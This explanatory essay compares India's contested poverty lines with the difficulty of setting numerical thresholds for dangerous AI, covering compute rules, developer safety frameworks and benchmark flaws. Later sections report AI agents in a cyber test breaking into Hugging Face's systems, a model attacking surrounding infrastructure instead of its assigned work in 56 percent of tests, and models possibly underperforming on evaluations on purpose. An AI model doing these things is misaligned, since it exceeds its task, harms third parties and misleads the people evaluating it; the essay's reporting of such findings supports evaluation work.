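To set a norm for food spending, the group averaged three figures from a separate national health survey: the share of children under five who were underweight, and the shares of men and of women who were too thin for their height. If the average was 35 percent, for example, the norm was the level of food spending that 35 percent of people fell below. People at the new national poverty lines spent 6 percent more on food than this norm, in both towns and villages. Among the 20 largest states, food spending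 at the line was at least 95 percent of the state's own norm in the rural areas of 17 states and the urban areas of 19.

This test is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that malnourished people are the ones who spend least on food. The group never checked whether households near its line were well nourished. Since families with larger budgets generally spend more on food, the test comes close to comparing the share of people who are poor with the share who are malnourished. In a 2010 interview quoted by The Hindu, Tendulkar said the group had "ensured" that food spending at the line met the norm derived from malnutrition data, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

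For education, the norm was the cost of sending every child aged 5 to 15 in the household to school, at the state's median cost per child. For health, the group multiplied the typical cost of a treatment or hospital stay by how often people needed one. Actual spending on education and health together exceeded the combined norm by 14 percent in rural areas and 22 percent in urban areas. In most states, spending reached at least 90 percent of the state's norm, and shortfalls were almost always due to hospital care.

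An average is also least informative for hospital care. Suppose 3 people in 100 go to hospital each year and a stay costs Rs 3,000. The norm is then Rs 90 per person per year, or Rs 7.50 a month, which looks affordable. But most people pay nothing, and the few who are hospitalized face a bill of more than five months' spending at the urban line, so a family can meet the norm and still be ruined by one illness.

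The group also looked at calories, but only as a check. People near the urban line ate 1,776 calories a day, and those near the rural line ate 1,999. Both figures were above the minimum for India of about 1,770, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had recently revised. They were more than 15 percent below the old Indian norms of 2,100 for urban areas and 2,400 for rural areas.

The group added that urban people near the line could afford 2,100 calories. At the price they were paying per calorie, the extra food needed to reach that level would have cost about Rs 57 a month, a tenth of their budget. The claim is defensible because they could have eaten cheaper food or given up other things, but their budgets left little room for this.

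It is a little unclear how independent these checks were. The Planning Commission report states that the group derived its lines quite independently of the norms, but its summary also says the group chose the urban anchor partly because it was consistent with the checks. If the members knew how the checks would come out when they settled on 25.7 percent, passing them is weaker evidence.

### Updating the line

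The group used the 25.7 percent anchor only once. From 2004–05 onwards, the lines were to follow prices. If the group had instead set the line to give the same headcount in every survey, measured urban poverty would have stayed at 25.7 percent however rich or poor the country became.

Under the rule, officials first raise each state's urban line by the change in its urban prices since 2004–05, measured with a Fisher index. They then use a new comparison of rural and urban prices within the state to get its rural line. After adding current spending on rent and transport, they count the people below each line and average the results. ISAS's *The Have and the Have nots* (2018) describes officials using the Fisher index this way for 2009–10.

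Unlike the old price adjustment, a Fisher index uses budget shares from both the old year and the new one, so each update reflects changes in what people buy. If poor families start spending more on phones, phone prices count for more in the index, but the standard of living that the line represents does not rise just because families now want phones.

The government first used the rule for 2009–10. The Lok Sabha's *Poverty Estimates* (2012), another written answer from a minister, gives the resulting national lines as Rs 673 in rural areas and Rs 860 in urban ones. Because of a severe drought that year, the survey office repeated its large survey in 2011–12. For that year, the Planning Commission's *Press Note on Poverty Estimates, 2011-12* (2013) gives lines of Rs 816 in rural areas and Rs 1,000 in urban ones, with 25.7 percent of rural people, 13.7 percent of urban people and 21.9 percent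 of all Indians below them. The rural poverty rate matches the old urban anchor by coincidence.

The group also planned for changes to the survey. The survey office was about to try a new version of mixed recall, which asked about some foods over the past 7 days instead of 30. The group recommended handling any switch as it had handled the last one, by finding the headcount under the old questions and then the spending level that gave the same headcount under the new ones. This requires data collected both ways, so the group urged the office to publish both sets of results for 2009–10.

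## What did critics say, and has the line lasted?

Critics attacked the Tendulkar line within weeks of its publication, mostly for being too low. The government accepted it in January 2011 but faced a public controversy over it that September. By June 2012 it had appointed another expert group, led by C. Rangarajan, to reconsider the line. No government seems to have adopted that group's line or any other since. The Tendulkar line is still India's most recent official one, although officials last used it for a poverty estimate in 2013.

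### The inherited anchor

The Tendulkar group rejected the old calorie norm but kept a headcount that came from it. In The Hindu in 2013, the economist R. Ramakumar objected that every Tendulkar line, for every state and village, was therefore derived from the old urban line. People's Democracy (2014), a weekly of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), added that by 2004–05 people at the urban line no longer ate 2,100 calories a day, so the group had applied a lower standard to all its other lines.

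Y. K. Alagh, who had headed the 1979 task force, was just as dismissive. *Can we trust India's poverty figure?* (Menon, 2013) quotes him saying his own forty-year-old line was "in tatters" and recalling that he told Tendulkar the new method made no sense. According to Alagh, Tendulkar replied that he wanted to keep a link to the past.

It is reasonable to want a link to the earlier line, because critics can always accuse a group that picks a new number of choosing a convenient one. But the group kept the link only for towns and sharply raised the rural poverty headcount. A link to the past also can't show that a line is high enough. The group relied for that on its checks against food, schooling and health spending, and the critics' objections to those checks were more damaging.

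### Calories and hunger

Ramakumar (2009), in *The Tendulkar Report*, agreed that calorie intake tracked nutrition poorly. But he objected that the Tendulkar group dropped the calorie norm and then was reassured that people at the new line happened to eat enough calories. He saw no reason why this should hold in later years. A national health survey in 2005–06 had found that 44 percent of rural children under three were underweight and 41 percent were stunted.

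Whether people at the line ate enough depends on the minimum of about 1,800 calories that the group took from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Madhura Swaminathan (2010), in *A methodology deeply flawed*, pointed out that this minimum is for light activity and the FAO's own example is a male office worker. A domestic worker who scrubs floors for eight hours a day needs more. Swaminathan also noted that countries with little undernourishment have average food supplies above 2,800 calories per person. That comparison is weaker, because a national average includes what the rich eat and is not a good measure of what a poor person needs.

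The economist Utsa Patnaik went further and argued that poverty had been rising all along. Patnaik (2010), in *The Tendulkar Committee Report on Poverty Estimation*, compares the official method to a college that reports fewer failures because it keeps quietly lowering the pass mark. She went back to the calorie norm in each survey and found the spending at which people reached it:

| Rural India, share counted as poor | 1983 | 1993–94 | 2004–05 |
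|---|---|---|---|
| Old official line | 45.6% | 37.2% | 28.3% |
| Tendulkar line | not calculated | 50.1% | 41.8% |
| Patnaik's line, from 2,400 calories | 70% | 74.5% | 86.7% |

All three rows use the same surveys, but the last shows the opposite trend. Patnaik's analogy works only if 2,400 calories was as good a measure of need in 2005 as in 1973, and Deaton and Drèze's evidence on lighter work and better health gives some reason to doubt that. Only about one villager in eight is above her line, so it would also be little use for deciding whom to help first.

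In the same article, Patnaik predicted that officials would soon announce a fall in rural poverty to about 35 or 36 percent. The figure for 2009–10 was 33.8 percent, but anyone who thought poverty was really falling would have made much the same forecast.

Subramanian, in *The Poverty Line III*, objects to fixing any bundle of goods. He argues that a poverty line should hold constant what people can do and be, such as being well nourished or decently clothed. He compares fixing the bundle to measuring two tables with rulers that match in weight but not in length. He faults all three expert groups since 1993 for fixing the bundle, and cites Patnaik's rising series as proof that the trend depends on an arbitrary choice of reference year. His principle also counts against Patnaik's method, because calories are only a means to being well nourished, and a porter and a clerk need different amounts.

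### What families pay and what they need

The Tendulkar group treated the median cost of sending a child to school as the amount a family ought to spend. Swaminathan objected that a median only measures what people pay. Suppose five families spend Rs 100, 200, 300, 900 and 3,500 a year on a child's schooling. The median is Rs 300 and the mean is Rs 1,000, so a family spending Rs 400 would meet a standard set at the median but not one set at the mean.

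The mean is no better as a measure of need, because rich parents who choose expensive schools pull it up. Swaminathan's stronger point is that nobody asked what the median spending bought. A child can be enrolled without proper notebooks or a uniform, and the parents may be borrowing to pay the fees. In health, families that go without treatment they can't afford also lower the typical spending that the group used as its norm.

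The best defence is that nobody had a better figure. *Counting the Poor* (Rangarajan and Dev, 2015) gives that reason for the later group's line, which used medians as norms "in the absence of any other normative criteria". An alternative would be to price what a school requires in each state, but someone would then have to decide what counts as required.

### How low is too low?

Ramakumar calculated in 2009 that the new method raised the daily rural line from Rs 12 to Rs 15 and the daily urban line from Rs 18 to Rs 19. The 77 percent of Indians who spent less than twice the old line spent an average of only Rs 16 a day. Many people therefore lived just above the new line, and programmes that used it as a cut-off would exclude them.

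Defenders replied that the line was consistent with international practice. Mihir Shah, a member of the Planning Commission, wrote that Tendulkar had set it to match the World Bank's dollar-a-day standard, and that it implied no judgement about whether the money was adequate. Ramakumar disputed both claims in The Hindu, and the group's report supports him. It remarks only that its line happened to fall close to, but below, $1.25 a day, and it explicitly calls spending near the line "adequate".

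The Cato Institute's *Why no applause 138 million exiting poverty* defends the line better by arguing that a low line is fine as long as everyone knows it measures extreme poverty. India could keep Tendulkar's line for extreme poverty and add a higher one for moderate poverty. The article also cites the World Bank's standard in support, but that standard comes from poor countries' own lines, so agreement with it mostly shows that other governments set low lines too.

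### The Rs 32 dispute

In September 2011 the Planning Commission told the Supreme Court that people counted as poor only if they spent less than Rs 781 a month in the countryside or Rs 965 in towns. Reporters converted these sums to Rs 26 and Rs 32 a day. Some television channels mistakenly assumed that the money was for food alone and showed that it could not buy a decent diet. Patnaik (2011), in *How Little can a Person Live on Today?*, explains that the urban figure allowed Rs 18 for food and Rs 14 for everything else, including rent, medicine and school. Patnaik put the cost of meeting the calorie norms at Rs 36 a day in villages and Rs 60 in towns.

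In March 2012, the Planning Commission's *Press note on poverty estimates, 2009-10* (2012) gave daily lines of Rs 22.42 and Rs 28.35. Anyone who remembered Rs 32 could have thought that the government had cut the line. Saumitra Chaudhuri, another member of the commission, explained to The New York Times (2012) that Rs 32 had been only a forecast. The right comparison was between Rs 29 in 2009–10 and Rs 19 in 2004–05, both from household surveys. His explanation was correct but came about six months too late. The Hindu reported that members of all parties attacked the estimates in Parliament. Within days, the government ordered a new review of the method. Ghosh's *Once More, without Feeling* recounts how the row started again when officials published the 2011–12 lines the following year.

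Much of the trouble came from publishing one number that people could use for several purposes. According to Macroscan's *Poor Minds*, the line was mainly meant to measure progress over time. The public took it as a claim about how much a person needs to live on, and poor families had reason to fear that it would be used as a cut-off for benefits. Shah reported that the government had decided to break the link between the line and entitlements, which addressed the fear about benefits but not the public's reading of the line. A regulator who published a single score as the threshold for dangerous AI could expect similar trouble, because people would take any lower score as proof that a model is safe.

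### The Rangarajan group's alternative

The government appointed the Rangarajan group only 18 months after accepting Tendulkar's method, whereas earlier expert groups had come 12 to 16 years apart. *A critical assessment of the Rangarajan panel report on poverty measurement*, published by Ideas for India, calls the appointment a knee-jerk reaction to bad publicity. The group reported in June 2014 and built its poverty line from three parts.

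For food, it set daily norms for calories (2,155 in rural areas and 2,090 in urban areas), protein and fat. It then ranked people by spending, divided them into twenty equal classes, and found the class whose diet met all three norms, which was the sixth from the bottom in rural areas and the fourth in urban areas. What people in that class spent on food became the food part of the line.

For clothing, rent, transport and education, the group used what people in the middle of the distribution spent. For everything else, it took the actual spending of the class that had met the food norms. The Planning Commission published these results for 2011–12:

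| Rs per person per month | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 554 | 656 |
| Clothing, rent, transport, education | 141 | 407 |
| Everything else | 277 | 344 |
| **Rangarajan line** | **972** | **1,407** |
| **Tendulkar line** | **816** | **1,000** |
| Share below Rangarajan line | 30.9% | 26.4% |
| Share below Tendulkar line | 25.7% | 13.7% |

By Rangarajan's method, 29.5 percent of Indians were poor, compared with 21.9 percent by Tendulkar's, a difference of about 93 million people. Rangarajan's lines are higher partly because his group used newer survey questions, which asked about some foods over the past week and picked up more spending. The change in questions accounts for about two-thirds of the increase in the rural line, but only 28 percent of the increase in the urban one.

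The questions matter even more for the headcounts. Applying Tendulkar's rupee line unchanged to the newer data lowers the 2011–12 headcount from 21.9 to 15 percent, according to The India Forum's *Poverty in India Over the Last Decade*. Tendulkar's group had advised against doing this.

Deaton and Drèze criticized the return to calorie norms. Rangarajan and Dev answered that without norms the minimum might be arbitrary, and that Rangarajan's group had used calories only to locate the food part of the line. They also treated the norm as a band, holding that people could eat 10 percent less without harm, which puts the bottom of the band at about 1,940 calories in rural areas and 1,880 in towns. By this test, the diets Tendulkar's group had found near its lines in 2004–05 were adequate in villages (1,999 calories) but not in towns (1,776), where it had anchored its method.

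The new method brought back an old oddity, with poverty higher in towns than in villages in about half the states. This happened because the group used separate rural and urban baskets, and because rent and transport cost the middle urban household so much. Under Tendulkar's method, poverty was higher in towns only in Punjab. Rangarajan and Dev suggested that poor villagers might be moving to the cities, but conceded that the pattern needed more study.

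The group also checked its line against a separate private survey. When it counted households in that survey as poor if they were unable to save, it got a very similar line. This is better evidence than comparing spending with median spending, though plenty of households that save nothing are not poor.

### Where the line stands in 2025 and 2026

According to Down To Earth's *Poverty lines, drawn conveniently*, the government that appointed Rangarajan's group did not accept its estimates, and the next government dropped Tendulkar's as well. *New Estimates of Poverty in India* describes how officials have since moved towards counting several kinds of deprivation at once. The India Forum (2025) concluded that no official line could be applied to the 2022–23 consumption survey, the first in over a decade.

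Ministers now tend to cite the World Bank for poverty figures. The finance minister publicized the Bank's October 2026 brief (The Indian Awaaz, *India Records Sharp Decline in Poverty*, 2026), and ministries planned to use its numbers to promote their schemes (Business Standard, *Ministries to showcase schemes that led to steep fall in poverty*, 2026).

The Bank's figures also depend on method. PIB, the government's press bureau, reported that 22.9 percent of Indians were extremely poor in 2011–12 under the old survey questions and the old line of $2.15 a day. With the newer questions, the figure was 16.2 percent. When the Bank raised its line to $3.00 in 2025, the 2011–12 figure rose to 27.1 percent. For 2022–23, the higher line raised the count of extremely poor Indians from about 34 million to 75 million.

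Recent estimates cover a huge range:

| Line | Survey year | Share below it |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank, $2.15 a day | 2022–23 | 2.35% |
| Tendulkar, updated | 2022–23 | 3–5% |
| World Bank, $3.00 | 2022–23 | 5.25% |
| Rangarajan, updated | 2022–23 | 8–11% |
| World Bank, $3.00 | 2023–24 | 2.6% |
| World Bank, $4.20 | 2023–24 | 16.1% |
| World Bank, $8.30 | 2023–24 | about 80% |

The 2023–24 figures are from Sinha (2026), *India's Poverty Success Story Needs a Second Look*, and the updated Tendulkar and Rangarajan figures are The India Forum's provisional estimates. Data For India's *The World Bank's estimates of poverty in India* puts $3.00 at about Rs 60 a day, which would make $4.20 about Rs 85. Raising the line by that Rs 25 multiplies the number of people counted as poor by six.

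Poverty has fallen since 2011–12 on each of the Bank's lines. The size of the fall is less certain because the old and new surveys are not comparable, and The India Forum's *The Great Indian Poverty Debate* (2025) describes the Bank's adjustments for this as contested. Business Today's *India's extreme poverty fell to 2.3% from 21.9% in 12 years* (2026) reports on a paper co-authored by the economist Arvind Panagariya, which estimates that between 234 million and 421 million people left poverty by 2023–24, depending on the threshold and method.

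With so few people left below the old lines, Bhalla and Bhasin's *Four facts on inclusive growth in India* (2025) calls for a new official line and proposes a relative one. According to Organiser's *India Eliminates Extreme Poverty* (2025), a line at 60 percent of the median would make 16.5 percent of Indians poor. Such a line would probably not have shown most of the recent improvement, since Rangarajan and Dev found that the share of Indians below a given fraction of the median hardly changes over time.

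Others have gone back to pricing food. The Thali Index, named after the Indian word for a plated meal, uses the government's own survey data. Prasanna (2026) writes in *India's falling poverty numbers v/s reality* that, by this measure, nearly 30 percent of Indians struggle to afford two balanced meals a day.

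## Why is one number a poor threshold for dangerous AI?

A single number is a poor threshold because a model's score can change for reasons unrelated to danger, and the danger can grow while the score stays the same. The leading AI developers seem to agree, since they mostly describe dangerous abilities in words. Lawmakers still rely on a number, training compute, because it is easy to apply. A serious weakness of thresholds written in words is that each company decides for itself when a model has crossed them.

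### What current thresholds rest on

The European Union's line of 10²⁵ operations creates only a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That law and New York's RAISE Act require developers to reduce catastrophic risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarizes these as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars in damage. California's law thus uses compute to select models and harm to describe the risks that concern it, but neither measure specifies what level of capability is too dangerous.

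A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European line. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just over, but the extra two trillion tokens probably don't make the model dangerous. The count also leaves out what people do with the model after training, such as giving it hacking tools or letting it work on one problem for a week.

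The three best-known developers use written frameworks, which differ most on cyberattacks:

| Developer | Newest framework | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | None |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | High: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
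| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | The model helps enough with major attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale (wording from version 3.0) |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current in December. Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Another threshold, for AI systems that could sabotage important work, depends partly on how heavily people rely on those systems.

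Only the remaining threshold, for automated research, includes numbers. Anthropic would consider it crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling is demanding because it means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double speed has to multiply it by 81.

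Anthropic writes that it can't yet give much detail in advance on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe, but concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision.

Crossing a threshold also binds Anthropic less than it used to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Since February 2026, the strictest measures have been recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other companies don't.

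OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities. The company has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as after release.

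Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", and its latest version added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers assessments against both kinds of level, threat modelling and independent testing. It lists fixed test sets under "additional" evaluations, which suggests that no single benchmark determines whether the model has reached a level.

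### The same ability under two policies

By April 2026, OpenAI had a formal rule that classed models able to automate finding and exploiting important software flaws as High and required stronger safeguards for them. It had been treating models this way since February. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had broadly similar cyber ability, but Anthropic's policy had no corresponding rule. Anterola and colleagues recount that version 2.2 of the policy described dangerous cyber abilities but left the threshold undecided, and that version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic continued to test for cyber ability, but no result would have triggered safeguards under the policy.

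Anthropic also took precautions. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company gave Mythos to a group of organizations that secure critical software in the six months to October, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Its generally available models have safeguards that block most cyber work. But only OpenAI had told outsiders in advance what level of cyber ability would require precautions, and a company can drop a precaution more easily if no published rule requires it.

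In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold, the first model to do so.

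Anthropic also delayed a model by six weeks at the end of November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei found the company's misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, below the standard he thought more capable models needed. That is a sensible reason to wait, but an outsider can't tell from it which model would have been safe to release, or whether less cautious managers would have waited.

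A cut-off on one benchmark would avoid this vagueness. Unfortunately, benchmark scores go wrong in several ways.

### Saturation and leaked answers

Some cyber tests are already close to saturation. Top scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, are about 93 percent.

A saturated test is of little use for setting a second, higher threshold. Suppose a regulator uses a 40-task test and sets a lower line at 60 percent and an upper one at 95 percent. A model reaches the upper line if it completes 38 tasks and falls short if it completes 37. If its true success rate is 95 percent, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 40), or about 3.4 percentage points, so luck could easily decide the result. Two models that both score 100 percent may also differ greatly in what else they can do.

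OpenAI ran into this with Astra, which scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company also worried that the model might have seen test material during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

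OpenAI's threshold described an ability, so the company could replace the test and keep the threshold. If the threshold had been a score of 90 percent on ExploitBench, OpenAI would have had to decide whether a suspect score counted, and then choose a new cut-off for a different set of tasks.

The Tendulkar group handled a similar switch, between two sets of survey questions, by matching headcounts. AI evaluators could run the same models on an old and a new test and match the cut-offs. But they would have to do it before the old test saturated, because they couldn't match the cut-offs if a dozen models were tied at 100 percent.

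Contamination resembles the trouble with the calorie norm, because it changes the relation between the indicator and the thing it stands for. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a share c of a test and can solve a share p of the remaining tasks. Its score is then

s = c + (1 − c)p

If the model has memorized 30 percent of the answers and its true success rate is 50 percent, it scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. It would cross a 60 percent threshold without having the capability the threshold was meant to detect. An evaluator who knew the memorized share, c, could correct the score, but c is usually unknown.

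An inflated score at least errs on the side of caution. A developer could also make the opposite mistake and blame contamination for a high score that was real. Writing fresh tasks, as OpenAI did, is better than either accepting the score or dismissing it, though it takes more work and has to be repeated.

Companies normally want high test scores, which they can advertise. But if crossing a threshold means expensive safeguards or a delay, they have a reason to want a low score, much as a household near the cut-off for benefits has a reason to look poor. The easiest way to get a low score is to test the model with few tools and little time. The model itself might also deliberately underperform, a possibility that Google DeepMind's testers now consider.

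### Tests that miss the dangerous skill

A benchmark can be enormous and still contain almost nothing about the ability in question. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, compared six general benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies named in the EU's Code of Practice, which spells out what the AI Act expects of developers. The benchmarks had 194,955 questions between them. The researchers used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge which abilities each question tested:

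| Ability | Questions |
|---|---|
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Offensive cyber skills | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

By contrast, more than 100,000 questions had some bearing on whether a model makes things up. MMLU, the largest benchmark in the set, has 115,700 questions, and the judge linked 16 of them to weapons of mass destruction. Getting all 16 right instead of all wrong would raise a model's MMLU score by about 0.014 percentage points.

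These small counts are less reliable than they look. To check the AI judge, the researchers had experts label 597 questions, and the experts' labels agreed well with the judge's overall. But if only 17 questions in the whole collection concern such weapons, a sample of that size would probably contain none of them, so the check is very little evidence of the judge's accuracy on the rare categories. MMLU also has whole subjects on virology and computer security, and a more generous judge might have counted many of those questions. Still, even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be only 170 out of nearly 195,000.

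A more important limit is the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues used widely used general tests, plus a newer expert-written exam, and left out dedicated tests of biological and cyber skills. Their survey of developers' documents shows that OpenAI and Anthropic use tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. The zeros therefore mean that a regulator couldn't rely on the widely used benchmarks to test for dangerous abilities, not that nobody tests for them.

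A general score may predict dangerous abilities that it doesn't test, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Prandi and colleagues cite research finding that general ability often explains high scores on safety benchmarks too. But this prediction is least reliable for a model with unusual training. A company could make a model dangerous by training it heavily on hacking or biology, even if its general score were only modest.

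Broad categories can also hide gaps, because the way someone labels the questions can make a test set look well stocked. Prandi and colleagues grouped the abilities and tendencies into larger risks, and 3,396 questions bear on the risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Only the same 17 test the ability itself. Most of the rest concern tendencies towards harmful use or lawbreaking, and 1,353 of them also count towards the risk of cyberattack.

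### Best performance and reliable performance

Most benchmark scores also don't measure how reliable a model is. Suppose a model always gets 80 of a test's 100 questions right and gets each of the other 20 right half the time. An evaluator who gives it one try per question will record a score of about 90, but the score would be about 81 if the model had to get each question right four times in a row.

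The difference matters for hacking and laboratory work, because some dangerous tasks depend on a model's best performance and others on its reliability.

An attacker who can check the results and try again needs only one success. A model that finds a working attack in 5 percent of attempts would score 5 percent on a benchmark, but if the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent.

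By contrast, a high success rate per step overstates the danger when an operation is long and any mistake is fatal. With a 97 percent chance of success at each step, a model completes 32 steps in a row only 38 percent of the time (0.97³²). At 85 percent per step, the chance is under 1 percent. Real attackers can often recover from a mistake, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty, but they show why a single score can't serve both this case and the earlier one, where the attacker's 5 percent understates the danger.

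### From a test score to harm

Even a perfect measure of ability would leave a gap between ability and harm. Anterola and colleagues model the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, succeed 2 percent of the time, and cause $1 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If an AI model helps them make 15,000 attempts and succeed 3 percent of the time, the expected harm rises to $450 million, so the model adds $250 million. A benchmark might help an evaluator estimate the 3 percent, but not the 15,000, which depends on how many criminals get access. If a restricted release cut the added harm by 90 percent, the same model with the same score would add only $25 million.

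The real inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold.

The gap between ability and harm also makes company thresholds hard to compare. OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model's help would add. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level but remain below Google DeepMind's threshold.

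Astra is a good example of ability and risk changing separately. It was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in OpenAI's tests it refused 91.5 percent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. About a fifth as many attempts got through. Astra still isn't safe, because an attacker with ten independent tries would succeed more than half the time, but a ranking by hacking score could differ from a ranking by risk.

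Models can also cause harm without a malicious user, and a capability score would not measure their tendency to do so. Earlier in 2026, AI agents taking a cyber test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from that test to see whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing their assigned work. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra in none.

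### The case for a single number

Despite these faults, a single number is easy to use. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and an auditor can check the estimate without seeing the model. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second will reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. An auditor who knows the number and type of chips and the training dates has most of the information needed for the check.

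Judging Astra took far more work. OpenAI needed more than three weeks to go from being unable to rule out the Critical level to concluding that Astra had reached it. In that time the company ran public and private benchmarks, and experts tested the model against real software. Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

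This is much better evidence than a benchmark score, but it still leaves room for argument. The threshold refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, and the expert tests OpenAI describes involved a browser and an operating system. OpenAI was probably right to treat that as enough. A company that wanted to avoid a delay could have read "many" more strictly, and outsiders would have had trouble proving it wrong.

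Anterola and colleagues worry that outsiders can't easily check whether a model has crossed a threshold, because companies often rely on private tests. A company with weak or vague thresholds can claim to meet much the same commitments as a stricter competitor, which puts pressure on the competitor to relax its thresholds. A public number is harder to reinterpret. If the rule is 60 percent on a published test under published conditions, anyone with access to the model can run the test, and a company whose model scores 65 percent has to stop or admit that it is breaking the rule.

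The harm from an inaccurate cut-off depends on what happens when a model crosses it. Suppose a cut-off flags ten models and careful testing finds that two are dangerous. If crossing the cut-off only triggers the careful testing, the error leads to eight unnecessary evaluations. If regulators use the cut-off to block releases, eight harmless models stay off the market. Dangerous models that score below the cut-off are a problem in both cases, and a cheap first test will miss some of them unless regulators set the cut-off low or add other grounds for a closer look.

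## Has anyone proposed a basket of benchmarks with a cut-off?

Yes, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published a proposal for one in October 2025. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines several benchmarks, which it calls a "basket of benchmarks", into one score and sets the cut-off at the score of a chosen model. This cut-off would pick out the most advanced models, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones. The Commission does not seem to have adopted the proposal or any other capability test.

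### The legal gap

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model can fall into that class by having "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The recital treats training compute as a first approximation and calls for benchmarks to supplement it, but it names no benchmark or score.

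To help fill such gaps, the Joint Research Centre assembled 15 outside experts, who wrote six studies between September 2024 and June 2025. The editors say the studies give their authors' opinions, not the Commission's position. Hobbhahn and colleagues intend their method to show whether a model is among the most capable, and they leave open whether it is suitable for classifying models as posing systemic risk.

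### Choosing the tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues would admit a benchmark to the basket if it is widely accepted, measures general abilities (or adds a skill that the other tests miss), is public, is cheap to run and is not saturated. They suggest rough guides for some of these. A widely accepted benchmark might have more than 100 citations, and a cheap one should cost no more than about $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's time. They propose six tests:

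| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge, with ten answer options per question |
| GPQA-diamond | Hard questions that can take a human expert over 30 minutes |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest of five levels of mathematics problems |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks |
| SWE-Bench-verified, 50 of 500 tasks | Work as a coding agent |
| MLE-Bench, "lite" version | Work as a machine-learning engineer |

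MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond include biology questions, but none of the six benchmarks is designed to test a dangerous skill such as hacking or making a pathogen.

A benchmark counts as saturated when the three best models all score within one percentage point of the maximum. That rule is probably too lenient. In the study's own data, the three best HumanEval scores are 97, 95 and 94 percent, so the benchmark is well short of saturated under the rule, although Hobbhahn and colleagues suspect that it no longer separates the leading models. Mislabelled questions can also keep every model below 99 percent forever. Under the study's proposal, the regulator could lower the ceiling in such cases, which fixes the problem but brings back some of the discretion a numerical rule was meant to remove.

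Companies need the questions to test their own models, but public questions make contamination more likely. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore suggest that the regulator could also keep some hidden tests.

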